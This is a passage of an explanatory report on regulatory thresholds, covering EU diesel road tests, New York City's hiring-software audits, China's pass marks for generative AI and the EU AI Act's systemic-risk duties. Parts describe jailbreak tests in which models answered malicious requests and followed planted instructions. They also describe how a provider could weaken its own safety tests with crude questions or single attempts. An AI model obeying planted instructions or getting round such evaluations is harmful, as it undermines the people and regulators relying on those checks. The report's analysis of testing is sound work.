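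The outcome left cities with no direct way to challenge a limit they considered too lenient. Member states can challenge a regulation without showing that it directly concerns them, but most of them had wanted a higher factor.

### How the factor fell to 1.10

The tolerance for measurement error shrank as the instruments and the rules for them improved. The original rules let readings for nitric oxide and nitrogen dioxide drift by 5 parts per million each. In 2017 the Commission halved the total drift allowed by setting a combined limit of 5 parts per million. The first review of the tolerance then produced estimates of 0.24 to 0.43, depending on the assumptions about drift, and the Commission chose 0.43. According to DieselNet's *EU*, a guide to the road test, the resulting factor of 1.43 replaced 1.5 before the higher factor ever applied.

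| | Factor | Road limit (mg/km) |
|---|---|---|
| New models from September 2017 | 2.1 | 168 |
| Planned for January 2020 | 1.5 | 120 |
| In force from January 2020 | 1.43 | 114 |
| Euro 6e, adopted in August 2022 | 1.10 | 88 |

Further cuts took longer. The JRC lowered its estimate of the error to 0.32 in 2020 and 0.23 in 2021, but the legal tolerance was still 0.43, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Clean Mobility*. After the 2018 ruling, the Commission asked Parliament and the member states to write the factor into the law itself. Agence Europe's *Dieselgate, Member States want to maintain control of conformity factor* reports that in December 2019 the governments backed 1.43 and agreed that decisions about the factor should remain political. Parliament wanted to abolish the factor from September 2022, so that a car would have to meet the limit on its road reading alone. The Council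 of the EU, which represents the governments, insisted that an allowance for instrument error was still necessary. The two sides were still deadlocked in April 2021.

Transport & Environment calculated from manufacturers' data that by then 87% of cars met the limits without the allowance. Under Euro 6e, the latest stage of Euro 6, the factor is 1.10, and the regulation now calls the extra 0.10 an error margin.

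The legal limit set in 2007 stayed at 80 mg/km throughout, while the amount a new diesel car could emit in the road test fell from 168 to 88 mg/km. Both the original leniency and the later tightening were therefore invisible in the limit itself. The tolerance of 0.5 came down because the Commission had tied it to instrument error, which the JRC could measure. No measurement could show whether the additional 0.6 in the first step was too generous, because that depended on how much time manufacturers deserved.

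## New York City's audits of hiring software

New York City requires employers to test their hiring software for bias but doesn't set a result the software must achieve, so an employer can publish a very bad result and keep using the tool. The European road test at least had a legal limit, though a car could exceed it and still pass.

### What Local Law 144 requires

Many employers use software to score, rank or sort job applicants. Software that learns from past hiring decisions can repeat the prejudices behind them. Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) mentions a tool that marked down applicants whose CVs contained the word "women's", as in "women's chess club".

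The New York City Council's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) was the first law in the world to require bias audits of commercial hiring software, and the city began enforcing it on 5 July 2023. Employers that use a covered tool to screen candidates for a job or a promotion have three duties:

- They must have an independent auditor test the tool for bias by race and sex at least once a year.
- They must post a summary of the results on their website.
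- They must tell candidates who live in the city about the tool at least 10 business days before using it.

Fines range from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) set out how to measure bias in its *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023). Auditors calculate an impact ratio for each group:

impact ratio = selection rate of the group ÷ selection rate of the most selected group

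Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and the software selects 50 of the men and 30 of the women. The selection rates are 50% and 30%, so the impact ratio for women is 30 ÷ 50, or 0.6. American employment regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as a reason to look into possible discrimination. This "four-fifths rule" is a rule of thumb, and an employer may be able to justify a lower ratio by showing that its criteria are relevant to the job.

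Local Law 144 sets no minimum impact ratio, whether 0.8 or any other. DCWP confirms in its guidance that the law requires no specific action based on audit results, though other anti-discrimination laws still apply. One of the sample audits in DCWP's rules, for a tool that scores "culture fit", gives Asian women a ratio of 0.33. An employer with that result would comply with Local Law 144 by posting the summary and notifying candidates.

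### Which tools the law covers

The law applies to software that issues a score, classification or recommendation and is "used to substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making", as Inside Privacy's *NYC Artificial Intelligence Rule to Take Effect July 5, 2023* quotes it. DCWP's rules limit this phrase to cases where the employer relies on the software's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions drawn from other factors.

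Suppose an employer gives the software's score a weight of 40%, an interview 40% and references 20%. The score does not outweigh the interview, so the employer needs no audit, as long as it never rejects anyone on the score alone or uses the score to overrule other conclusions. If the employer raises the score's weight to 45% and cuts the interview's to 35%, the same software needs an audit every year. Applicants cannot see these weights, and the employer decides for itself whether the law applies.

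Other definitions exclude more tools. The rules define a candidate as someone who has applied for a specific position, so they don't cover software that searches for people to recruit. They also don't cover scoring formulas whose inputs and weights a person chose, even if the formulas are biased.

For *Auditing Work*, Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 auditors and other experts and concluded that most companies considered their tools exempt. Interviewees who knew how the law was drafted said that AI vendors and large employers had lobbied to weaken the definition. In public comments on the rules, civil society groups asked DCWP to remove the words "substantially assist" because employers could use them to declare themselves exempt. Industry wanted to keep the words, and DCWP kept them.

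DCWP could not delete the council's phrase from the law, but it could have interpreted the phrase more broadly. It had received warnings about the loophole before it adopted the final rules, so an honest mistake is unlikely. But industry did not get everything it wanted. The final rules defined artificial intelligence more broadly than the previous draft, and they still required an independent auditor, although one hiring platform had wanted to use an internal team instead.

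### How a biased tool can get a good ratio

Even when an employer accepts that the law applies, the required calculation can miss serious bias. For a tool that scores applicants, auditors compare the share of each group that scores above the median. Suppose 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, but the 20 highest scores all belong to men. The shares are equal, so the impact ratio is 1.0, yet an employer that interviews only the top 20 applicants will interview no women.

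The rules also let an employer rely on an audit that pools data from several companies, as long as the employer contributes its own data. Suppose its software selects 30 of 100 women and 50 of 100 men, while the other companies in the pool select 450 of 900 women and 450 of 900 men. The pooled rates are 48% and 50%, so the employer can publish a ratio of 0.96, even though the ratio for its own applicants is 0.6. Pooling can help small employers, which may have too little data for a meaningful audit, but the rules don't restrict it to them.

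Auditors also have much freedom to choose the data. They may leave out certain periods if they disclose the choice, according to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024). One auditor told Groves and colleagues that someone acting in bad faith could easily pick records that gave excellent results. Another described a client that had no data on sex and assumed that half its applicants were women.

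### What the Cornell students found

In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) checked how much of the required information a job seeker could find. In October and November 2023, 155 Cornell University students searched the websites and the LinkedIn and Indeed profiles of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. Most of the employers had hired Cornell graduates, so the sample leans towards professional jobs. The researchers verified the students' findings, then found two more audits by writing to the employers.

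| | Employers | Posted an audit | Posted a notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| With open jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Without open jobs there | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| Total | 391 | 18 | 13 |

The missing audits don't prove that about 95% of employers broke the law. An employer with no audit on its website may not use hiring software, or may use it in a way the law does not cover. It may also be unaware of the law, still be looking for an auditor, have hidden an embarrassing result, or have posted the audit where the students could not find it. A missing notice is even weaker evidence, because employers may send notices by post or email.

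Outsiders cannot tell whether an employer that has posted no audit is breaking the law, a problem Wright and colleagues call "null compliance." Of the 267 employers with jobs in the city, 14 posted an audit. If only those 14 used covered tools, all of them complied, but if half of the 267 did, only about one in ten complied. Of the 26 employers that completed a follow-up survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them, which nobody outside those companies could check.

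Only 9 of the 386 published impact ratios were below 0.8. But Wright and colleagues report that auditors told Groves and colleagues that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that level. Several auditors also had clients who paid for an audit and then decided not to publish it. Auditors sell a remedy for bias, so they have some reason to describe it as common, but employers also have a clear motive to hide bad results. Not publishing costs an employer at most $547,500 a year, if the city fines it for one violation a day at the top rate, while a published ratio below 0.8 could help applicants win a much more expensive lawsuit. The four-fifths rule may therefore work as an unofficial pass mark for publication, with employers withholding the audits that fail it.

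Published audits were also incomplete. The rules let auditors omit the impact ratio of any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, and employers left out a fifth of all ratios on these grounds, mostly for indigenous groups. The rule has a good statistical basis, because one more selection in a group of four people raises the group's selection rate by 25 percentage points. But the smallest groups in an employer's data may never get a ratio, however many years the audits continue.

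### The Comptroller's audit of enforcement

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, published a review of DCWP's enforcement of the law from July 2023 to June 2025. The review called enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). DCWP had examined the bias audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same set. DCWP had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

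The city depends on complaints to find violations, but applicants rarely know enough to complain because they cannot see how much weight an employer gives to a score. Wright and colleagues knew of no complaints when they published their study in 2024. An applicant who tried to complain might not have reached the right agency. When the Comptroller's staff made test calls about hiring tools to the city's 311 hotline, 75% of the calls never reached the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP).

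DCWP agreed to carry out most of the Comptroller's recommendations. It promised to route complaints properly, train staff, write down its procedures and, where appropriate, interview employers and ask for demonstrations of their tools. Interviews could matter most, because they would let DCWP check an employer's claim that its tool is exempt. DLA Piper and DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* both tell employers to expect stricter enforcement, but both firms sell help with compliance and so have a commercial interest in predicting it. Better enforcement would not change the standard, so a tool with a ratio of 0.33 would still satisfy the law.

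Legal changes since then have given employers with a low ratio more reason to fear state law and less reason to fear federal regulators. National Law Review's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use* reports that on 19 December 2025 New York State expressly allowed discrimination claims based on a practice's effects, without proof of intent. Courts in the state had already largely accepted such claims. At the federal level, an executive order of April 2025 told agencies to give such claims low priority. The state law could push an employer with a low ratio to replace the tool, or simply to keep the audit private.

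The New York City Council's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) requires a study of how these tools affect employees.

### Box-ticking or a rule that asked for too little

Some employers treated the audit as a formality. One published audit gave no impact ratios for race or ethnicity. Some early audits were done by another department of the same company, which the employer considered independent enough. DCWP's reviews, which found one problem in 32 companies, also look like a formality.

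Local Law 144 requires too little and lets employers decide whether it applies to them, which are more serious weaknesses than box-ticking. An employer that posts a ratio of 0.6 and changes nothing has fully complied. Most employers in the Cornell sample posted no audit, either because the law did not apply to them or because they ignored it.

The city had a reasonable case against a strict pass mark. Critics of the four-fifths rule say it has no solid empirical basis, and small groups can fall below 0.8 by chance. If a fair tool selects half of all applicants, it will select seven or fewer members of a group of 20 about 13% of the time. That gives a ratio of 0.7 or less if the comparison group's rate is exactly 50%. An audit that compares a dozen small groups would often find at least one apparent failure. But the city could have required an explanation or a second audit when a ratio fell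 below 0.8, without banning the tool, so its decision to attach no consequence to a low ratio is much harder to defend.

Since 1 January 2026, Illinois's human rights act has prohibited employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect in employment decisions, according to National Law Review's *States Take Aim at AI in Employment Decisions* (2026). An employer whose tool has that effect cannot comply by publishing evidence of it.

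### The case for disclosure alone

Supporters of Local Law 144 expected disclosure to work without a pass mark. Applicants could avoid employers with biased tools, which would give employers a reason to buy fairer ones. Supporters also expected demand for audits to create a profession able to do them well.

Applicants have gained little so far. The Cornell students were trained and knew what to look for, but they clicked through an average of 17 pages in search of a notice and 19 in search of an audit, often without success. None of the 13 distinct audits they found explained the results well enough to help someone decide whether to apply. DCWP's rules don't require employers to offer another selection process, although DLA Piper writes that applicants have a right to opt out. Someone who distrusts the software may have to apply elsewhere. They also won't know whether human recruiters would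 be fairer, because no law requires employers to publish the recruiters' ratios.

The argument that the law could help an auditing profession develop is stronger. One auditor told Groves and colleagues that the law was like a first pancake, which always comes out badly but makes the later ones better. Auditors said the law had prompted clients to document their tools, and staff outside the technical teams had begun to discuss how their companies should use AI. But the auditors were describing work that employers paid them to do, and they disagreed about basic matters such as whether an auditor may also advise the client on how to fix a tool. A profession could still develop, but it would need common standards and reliable access to vendors' data, neither of which the law provides.

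Wright and colleagues also credit the law with making employers ask whether they need these tools at all. One company said it had stopped using them for jobs in New York City but still used them elsewhere. That reduces bias from software, but overall discrimination may rise or fall depending on how the company now chooses between applicants.

Disclosure would work better if employers could not exempt themselves so easily. Wright and colleagues propose covering any system that turns applicants' data into a score or ranking, however much weight the employer says it gives the result. They also propose requiring audits in a standard format in one public register. The city could then compare the register with what vendors sell and ask employers missing from the register why they had not filed.

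## China's pass marks for generative AI services

Unlike New York City's law, China's rules for chatbots, image generators and other public services that generate content include several pass marks. The main one requires at least 90% of a model's answers in a test to be acceptable. *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), national standard GB/T 45654-2025 from the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China, contains these marks and took effect on 1 November 2025.

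### How the standard supports the filing of services

Since August 2023, a provider in China has had to file a generative AI service with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator, if the service could influence public opinion or mobilise people. The provider must also pass a security assessment before releasing the service. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, explain that the provider has to show, among other things, that its model upholds "core socialist values", avoids discrimination and respects people's rights.

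The standard turns these broad duties into numbers. It is formally a recommendation, but its introduction lists support for filing among its purposes. It grew out of *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), guidance published the year before by TC260, the committee in charge of the standard. Under that guidance, providers were to assess themselves and submit a report when they filed.

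Providers file through their local cyberspace authority, according to Xinhua's *346 generative AI services filed with Cyberspace Administration of China* (2025). *China's AI Landscape*, from the newsletter ChinaTalk, reports that the process typically takes two to five months. By the end of 2025, 748 services had completed national filing, 446 of them that year, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). These figures count only successful filings, so they don't show how many services failed.

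### How the test works

An answer is acceptable if it contains none of 31 types of risk, which the standard divides into five groups:

- Eight types conflict with core socialist values, such as incitement to overthrow the socialist system, promotion of terrorism, pornography and harmful false information.
- Nine are forms of discrimination, for example by ethnicity, sex or age.
- Five are commercial violations, such as revealing trade secrets.
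- Seven violate other people's rights, for example by defaming them, invading their privacy or endangering their health.
- Two concern inaccurate or useless answers in sensitive services, such as medical information.

Appendix B describes four checks on a model's answers, and a model must pass all of them.

| Check | Smallest question bank | Smallest sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable answers, judged by people | 2,000 | 1,000 | At least 90% |
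| Acceptable answers, judged by software | The same bank | 1,000 | At least 90% |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 | 300 | At most 5% refused |

For the first two checks, testers write a bank of questions that covers all 31 types of risk and every language and medium the service supports. They ask the model at least 1,000 of these questions, chosen at random. People judge one sample of the answers, and testers check the other sample with keyword lists and classification models, which are programs trained to sort text or images into categories.

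A model that refused every question would produce no unacceptable content and would also pass the third check, but it would fail the fourth. The questions a model should answer in the fourth check include some about China's political system, history and heroic martyrs, so a provider can't pass by blocking every political topic.

The standard also has pass marks for training data. Providers may not use a source if more than 5% of its content is illegal or "unhealthy", and in a manual check of at least 4,000 items from the final data, at least 96% must be acceptable. ChinaTalk's *China's GenAI Content Security Standard* reports that Chinese industry analysts call this approach "safe in, safe out". The approach may help, but clean training data can't replace testing the model's output, because a model can combine harmless facts into a harmful answer.

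### What a score of 90% permits

A model can give 100 unacceptable answers to 1,000 questions and still pass. The test is long enough that luck has little effect on the result, but it counts every unacceptable answer equally, so 100 answers that promote terrorism lower a model's score by the same amount as 100 that insult old people.

The share of unacceptable answers the public sees can be lower than the 10% the test allows, because the test questions deliberately touch on risky subjects that most users rarely raise. The 90% mark also applies to the model's raw output, before any filter. The standard separately requires providers to screen what users type and to suspend those who repeatedly enter prohibited content. A 90% pass mark is therefore easier to defend for the model than for the finished service.

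Averaging across types of risk is harder to defend. Appendix B uses a single rate over the whole sample and sets no minimum for any type of risk. If each of the 31 types has the same number of questions, a model can fail every question in three types, answer all the others acceptably, and still pass these checks with a score of 28/31, or 90.3%.

The types don't need equal weight, however, which makes the problem worse. The bank must contain at least 50 questions on each of the 17 types in the first two groups, but only 20 on each of the other 14. In a bank of 2,000 questions, a type with 20 makes up 1% of the total. A model could fail every question in nine such types, including privacy, defamation and danger to people's health, and still score about 91%.

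The refusal check partly closes this gap for the 17 types that concern socialist values and discrimination. If the questions a model should refuse are split equally among these types, a model that answers every question of one type refuses 16/17, or 94.1%, just below the pass mark. But the refusal bank needs only 20 questions of each type out of 500. If a bank has only 20 questions designed to elicit support for terrorism, a model could answer all of them, refuse the rest and pass with 96%. The other 14 types don't have to appear in the refusal bank at all.

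Regulators could fix this by adding a minimum score for each type of risk, but they would need a longer test, because a sample of 1,000 questions may contain only about ten on a given type.

### Who writes the questions and marks the answers

TC260's 2024 guidance let a provider do the assessment itself or hire another organisation to do it. A provider that did its own assessment needed at least three responsible people to sign the report, including the company's legal representative. The 2025 standard is for providers to apply and for regulators and outside evaluators to use as a reference, and it doesn't restrict testing to any one of them.

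A provider that tests itself can write both the questions and the marking rules. Appendix B specifies how many questions the question bank needs, which risks they must cover and how often to update them (at least once a month), but not how difficult they should be. It doesn't require testers to repeat or rephrase questions the model refuses. A provider could therefore fill the bank with crude questions that any recent model would handle safely, like those the invented model Larch refused.

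The standard also suggests that developers collect questions that draw risky answers from their model, use them to improve it and then retest it. This is good engineering, but the standard doesn't require different questions for the final assessment. Monthly updates to the test questions would help only if the new ones differed enough from those used to improve the model.

### The companies among the drafters

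The preface to the standard lists 41 drafting organisations, including 23 companies, among them DeepSeek, Baidu, Alibaba Cloud and Huawei Cloud. At least two of these companies, DeepSeek and Baidu, have filed their own services, so they helped write a test they have to pass. The other drafters are state institutes and universities, including Tsinghua, Peking University and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security.

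Companies could have asked for an easy test, but their presence doesn't prove that they did. Developers are useful to include because they know how models fail, and companies sit on standards committees elsewhere too. Some of these companies sell chips or security products and may have had little interest in a low pass mark. The police ministry's institute is unlikely to have wanted models to produce subversive content. The preface doesn't record who proposed the 90% threshold.

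DeepSeek can't have lowered the pass marks for output and refusals when it joined the drafters, because the 2024 guidance, which it did not help to draft, already had the same marks. Baidu, Alibaba Cloud and Huawei Cloud helped to draft both that guidance and the later document. Whatever their influence, the committee kept the marks unchanged while developers released much better models, which usually makes a fixed test easier to pass.

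### American tests of Chinese models

The closest thing to an outside check is a September 2025 evaluation by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones. When testers used a common jailbreak, a prompt designed to get round a model's safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model responded to nearly all openly malicious requests, while the American models responded to fewer than one in ten. DeepSeek's models were also much more likely to abandon a user's task and follow malicious instructions that testers had planted.

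CAISI has a stake in such findings. In the announcement, the US commerce secretary called the work an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI" and said that American AI dominates. The US government had already instructed CAISI, in its AI plan, to evaluate Chinese models and look for security weaknesses in them. Still, CAISI has also published results favorable to Chinese developers, and the gap between DeepSeek and the American models was too large to be explained by a small bias in the method.

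TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* explains that CAISI ran the models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, on its own computers instead of using DeepSeek's service. The service that DeepSeek had filed may have filters that block some of the answers CAISI obtained. But the Chinese pass mark also applies to a model without filters, so the two tests are more alike in this respect than they first appear.

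It is harder to tell whether Chinese officials ever assessed these versions of the model. According to ChinaTalk, DeepSeek has a single registry entry for both V3 and R1, and the registry generally does not show updates to filed models. The standard requires providers to reassess a model in-house after an important update.

The American results don't show that DeepSeek would fail the Chinese test, because the two tests cover different things. TechRepublic mentions phishing and malware among the requests that DeepSeek's models answered, but the Chinese standard lists neither as a separate type of risk. A tester could include them under "other content prohibited by laws and administrative regulations", but could also fill that category with other content. The standard calls for providers to monitor user input for malicious attacks but sets no pass mark for how well a model resists jailbreaks.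 A model can therefore meet every numerical mark and still help a criminal who uses a cleverly worded request.

Newer Chinese models are safer in some ways. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the Beijing company's model refused most openly malicious hacking requests, with or without a jailbreak. But it refused none of ten practical tasks that involved building software to exploit security flaws. It answered sensitive biological questions less often than other Chinese models but much more often than American ones. CAISI tested the commercial American models with their developers' filters switched on and GLM-5.2 without any added filters, so part of the gap may come from the filters. GLM-5.2 might also perform differently on Z.ai's own service.

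Chinese researchers have raised similar concerns. Zhang and colleagues report that a government-affiliated institute tested 15 code-writing models from Zhipu (now Z.ai), DeepSeek and Qwen in 2025 and rated two of them high risk, a finding that rivalry with the United States can't explain. One worry was how often people without professional skills could get complete attack code.

### A benchmark based on the Chinese rules

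*Benchmarking LLM Compliance with China's AI-Generated Content Regulations* (Cui, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on what the Chinese rules cover. The researchers wrote 203 of the 2,303 Chinese-language questions themselves, about China's constitution. The other 2,100 came from a dataset by Fudan University and the China Electronics Standardization Institute. Both helped to draft the standard, so the benchmark is only partly independent of the people who set the pass marks. Three AI models judged the answers by majority vote, using guidance from legal experts.

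Some models scored far above 90%, including Claude 4.5, from the American company Anthropic, at 98.3% and the Chinese model Qwen3 at 98.0%. Five of the 11 foreign models met the compliance threshold, although their developers presumably did not build them mainly for Chinese regulators. That suggests a good modern model can easily pass, wherever it was developed.

But some models fail the test. DeepSeek-7B, a small model and not the company's main product, scored 86.4%, and Yi-34B, an older Chinese model, scored only 73.2%. Cui and colleagues suggest that Yi-34B did badly because its developer released it before the 2024 guidance. If so, the rules may have pushed developers to improve their models, as such rules should. General progress in training could also explain the difference, and comparing a few models can't separate the two explanations.

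Cui and colleagues also tried two jailbreaks. One told the model to adopt a dangerous persona that was hostile to socialism. The other added an order to answer without refusing. The average compliance rates were:

| | Original question | Hostile persona | Persona and order to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese models | 97.0% | 98.8% | 90.6% |
| Foreign models | 88.6% | 75.4% | 61.4% |

The Chinese models averaged above 90% even with the stronger jailbreak, whereas DeepSeek's models complied with almost every harmful request in CAISI's test. The two tests used different models and jailbreaks, which partly explains the contrast. The persona in the Chinese study also announced its opposition to socialist values, which may have made the models more cautious. Still, the results fit the idea that Chinese developers train their models heavily on politically sensitive content and less on requests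 for help with crime.

The study also shows that a test result can depend on who marks it. Three legal experts independently judged 249 of the sampled questions, and their agreement was 0.61 on a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means complete agreement. If specialists disagree this often about what the rules allow, a provider that marks its own test could in good faith decide many doubtful cases in its own favour.

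### Whether the test is easy for its own purpose

Whether the Chinese test is easy depends on its purpose. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, translated the standard. Its *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Feedback)* describes an earlier version as mainly meant to stop AI systems from producing content that the Communist Party finds objectionable, from pornography and hate speech to criticism of the Party's monopoly on power. Zhang and colleagues likewise write that China's AI rules mainly address harmful content and security rather than preventing catastrophes.

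The test is strictest on content that conflicts with socialist values, where the state's political concerns are strongest, and on discrimination, so its emphasis is not purely political. Both topics get more questions than privacy or trade secrets, and the refusal check also covers both.

Officials can also demand more than the written rules require. ChinaTalk's *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics* reports that filing a large model involves several rounds of direct testing by the authorities, and is much harder than the older registration of algorithms, which was largely a formality. If officials ask their own questions, a provider can't rely on a crude question bank, and a model that scores 95% on the provider's test may still be rejected. The published 90% would then be only the minimum for applying. The threshold for launching would be secret, so officials could relax it without anyone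 noticing.

The behaviour of Chinese models suggests that developers take the political requirements seriously, at least in Chinese. When CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, the model agreed with about 26% of the Party's talking points when questioned in Chinese and 7% in English. The standard requires question banks in every language a service supports, so the difference may mean that developers or officials check English less carefully. It could also reflect differences between the Chinese and English texts the model learned from. CAISI measured agreement with the Party's positions, not the share of acceptable answers, so its figures can't show whether the model would pass.

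However, CSET writes in its introduction to the final text, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), that it is unclear how enforceable the stricter requirements are, given fierce competition and how quickly Chinese companies update their models. Strict testing at the first filing would do little if a company could later replace the model and assess the new version itself.

The test is easy to pass on dangers such as weapons and hacking because it hardly measures them. The committee's 2024 guidance told providers to watch for AI that could deceive people, copy itself, write malware or help create biological or chemical weapons, but it set no test for any of this. The 2025 standard omits the warning. A separate, non-binding government framework does cover weapons of mass destruction and loss of human control, so the committee may have left these risks to other documents. Zhang and colleagues recommend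 that regulators require developers to test for catastrophic risks and to commit in advance to safety measures if a model crosses a dangerous threshold. They see the numerical pass marks for content as evidence that Chinese regulators would be willing to set such thresholds.

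## The European Union's rules for general-purpose AI models

The European Union's AI Act covers dangers that China's test hardly measures, such as weapons and hacking, but it sets no passing score. The companies that build the most advanced models decide how much risk is acceptable and judge whether their own models stay within that limit. The law does set a numerical threshold to determine which models these duties cover.

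### The scope threshold

A general-purpose AI model, such as one behind a chatbot, can serve many purposes. Every company that provides one in the EU must document it, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. If the model poses "systemic risk", the provider must also assess and reduce the danger of large-scale harm. Under *Article 51* of the AI Act, regulators presume that a model has the capabilities behind such risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single calculations). The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) put the cost of training such a model at tens of millions of euros.

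A provider can contest the presumption of systemic risk by showing that its model's capabilities pose none (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models*, 2025). The Commission itself can also designate a model as a systemic risk.

Suppose a company called Millbrook trains a model called Rowan with 8 × 10²⁴ operations, then uses another 3 × 10²⁴ to fine-tune it, or train it further to improve it. If the fine-tuning counts, the total is 1.1 × 10²⁵ and the presumption applies. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) explains that it probably does count, because the law's recitals include all activities meant to improve a model before release. But Millbrook calculates the total itself, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that regulators have no independent technical way to verify it.

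### What a tenfold increase would do

The Commission can change the threshold without a new act of Parliament, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites a recommendation to raise it to 10²⁶. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives estimates of how many publicly available models exceeded each figure in April 2025, and forecasts for the end of 2028:

| | Above 10²⁵ | Above 10²⁶ | Would leave the regime |
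|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | About 30 | 2 | About 28 |
| End of 2028 (median forecasts) | 165 | 81 | About 84 |

In April 2025, raising the threshold to 10²⁶ would have exempted more than nine in ten of these models from the systemic-risk duties. CSET lists GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Grok 3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet among the models above 10²⁵. At least two of those four would have been exempted, because only two models exceeded 10²⁶. The number of models above each threshold has surely grown since. By the end of 2028, the same change would exempt only about half of the models, though the forecasts are uncertain (the 90% range for models above 10²⁵ is 103 to 306) and not every model counted would fall under the Act. Rowan would be exempted in either case, but Millbrook would keep its documentation and copyright duties.

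A higher threshold would fit the Act's definition of systemic risk, which refers to capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The independent experts who led the drafting of the EU's code of practice assumed that only 5 to 15 providers would face these duties. In a statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they warned that the current threshold might soon cover hundreds of models. The research group Epoch AI concludes that any threshold based on training compute must either rise over time or cover many models.

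But "most advanced" is a relative standard. A model that could help criminals break into a hospital's network in 2025 will still be able to do so in 2028, when it is far behind the best models. Cheaper computing is a reason to raise the threshold, but better algorithms let smaller models do more, which is a reason to lower it. Article 51 mentions both developments but contains no formula for weighing them.

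### How a provider sets its own limit

The Act requires providers to "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks", but CSET points out that it is unclear what this means in practice. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) supplied much of the detail in the safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. Companies can voluntarily follow the Code to show that they comply with the Act. Soares (2026) reports in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed it, but Meta did not.

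A provider that signs the safety chapter has to do the following:

1. It identifies the systemic risks of its model. These always include four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons or accidents; loss of human control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.
2. For each of the four, it defines risk tiers based on what a model can do. The tiers must be measurable, and there must be at least one that the model has not reached.
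3. It explains how it will use the tiers to decide whether a risk is acceptable, and adds a safety margin.
4. It tests the model and releases it only if it judges each risk, and the overall risk, to be acceptable.
5. It sends a report justifying this decision to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

The Code deliberately doesn't specify any test score or level of danger at which a provider must stop. The European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) contained no key performance indicators and said companies and campaigners should not expect any in the final version.

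The Code is more demanding about the quality of testing. Testers must use state-of-the-art elicitation and at least match the skill of the people likely to misuse the model. They also need enough time, which the Code suggests is 20 business days for most evaluations.

The AI Office also receives the provider's full safety framework, which contains the tiers, and all test results relevant to a model's systemic risks. The results come with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. On request, the office can get more samples, a detailed description of the model's architecture and a record of the provider's main decisions.

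A provider doesn't need the AI Office's approval before releasing a model, whereas an American drug company has to wait for its regulator's decision. The provider has to submit its report by the time it puts the model on the market. If the Office thinks the provider is acting in good faith, the provider can submit a shorter interim report and send the full one up to 15 business days later.

### Where a lenient regulator could accept a weak criterion

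Millbrook has signed the Code and defines three tiers for cyberattacks:

- Tier 1: Rowan can explain well-known attacks.
- Tier 2: Rowan can help a novice break into a small company's network.
- Tier 3: Rowan can shut down a national power grid without human help.

Millbrook declares the risk acceptable as long as Rowan stays below tier 3. Rowan has reached tier 2, so it passes, even though it might be able to help with an attack on a hospital, which falls between tiers 2 and 3. A lenient AI Office could accept these tiers because they are measurable and Rowan has not reached the highest. *Safety and Security Framework* (2025), a free template from the nonprofit METR, has sections on risk acceptance and safer models. Templates save small companies work, but they make it easier to produce a complete document with poor tiers.

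Suppose the Office insists on a better limit. Millbrook writes 20 realistic hospital break-in tasks and agrees that Rowan reaches the new tier if it completes 10 of them. Millbrook gives Rowan one attempt at each task, and Rowan completes 8. With five attempts, it might have completed 13. The Code requires testers to match likely attackers, so the Office could accept this result only by assuming that criminals would give up after one failed attempt.

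The safety margin is also negotiable, because the Code only requires it to be "appropriate" and to allow for uncertainty. With a margin of one task, Rowan must score below 9, so it passes with its score of 8. But a model with an even chance of completing each task would also pass about 25% of the time. With a margin of three tasks, the score must be below 7, so Rowan fails and the other model would pass only about 6% of the time.

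If Rowan fails, Millbrook can add safeguards, such as a filter that blocks requests for help with break-ins, and assess Rowan again. Under the Code, the filter should withstand jailbreaks, but a lenient Office could accept a test that used only crude requests.

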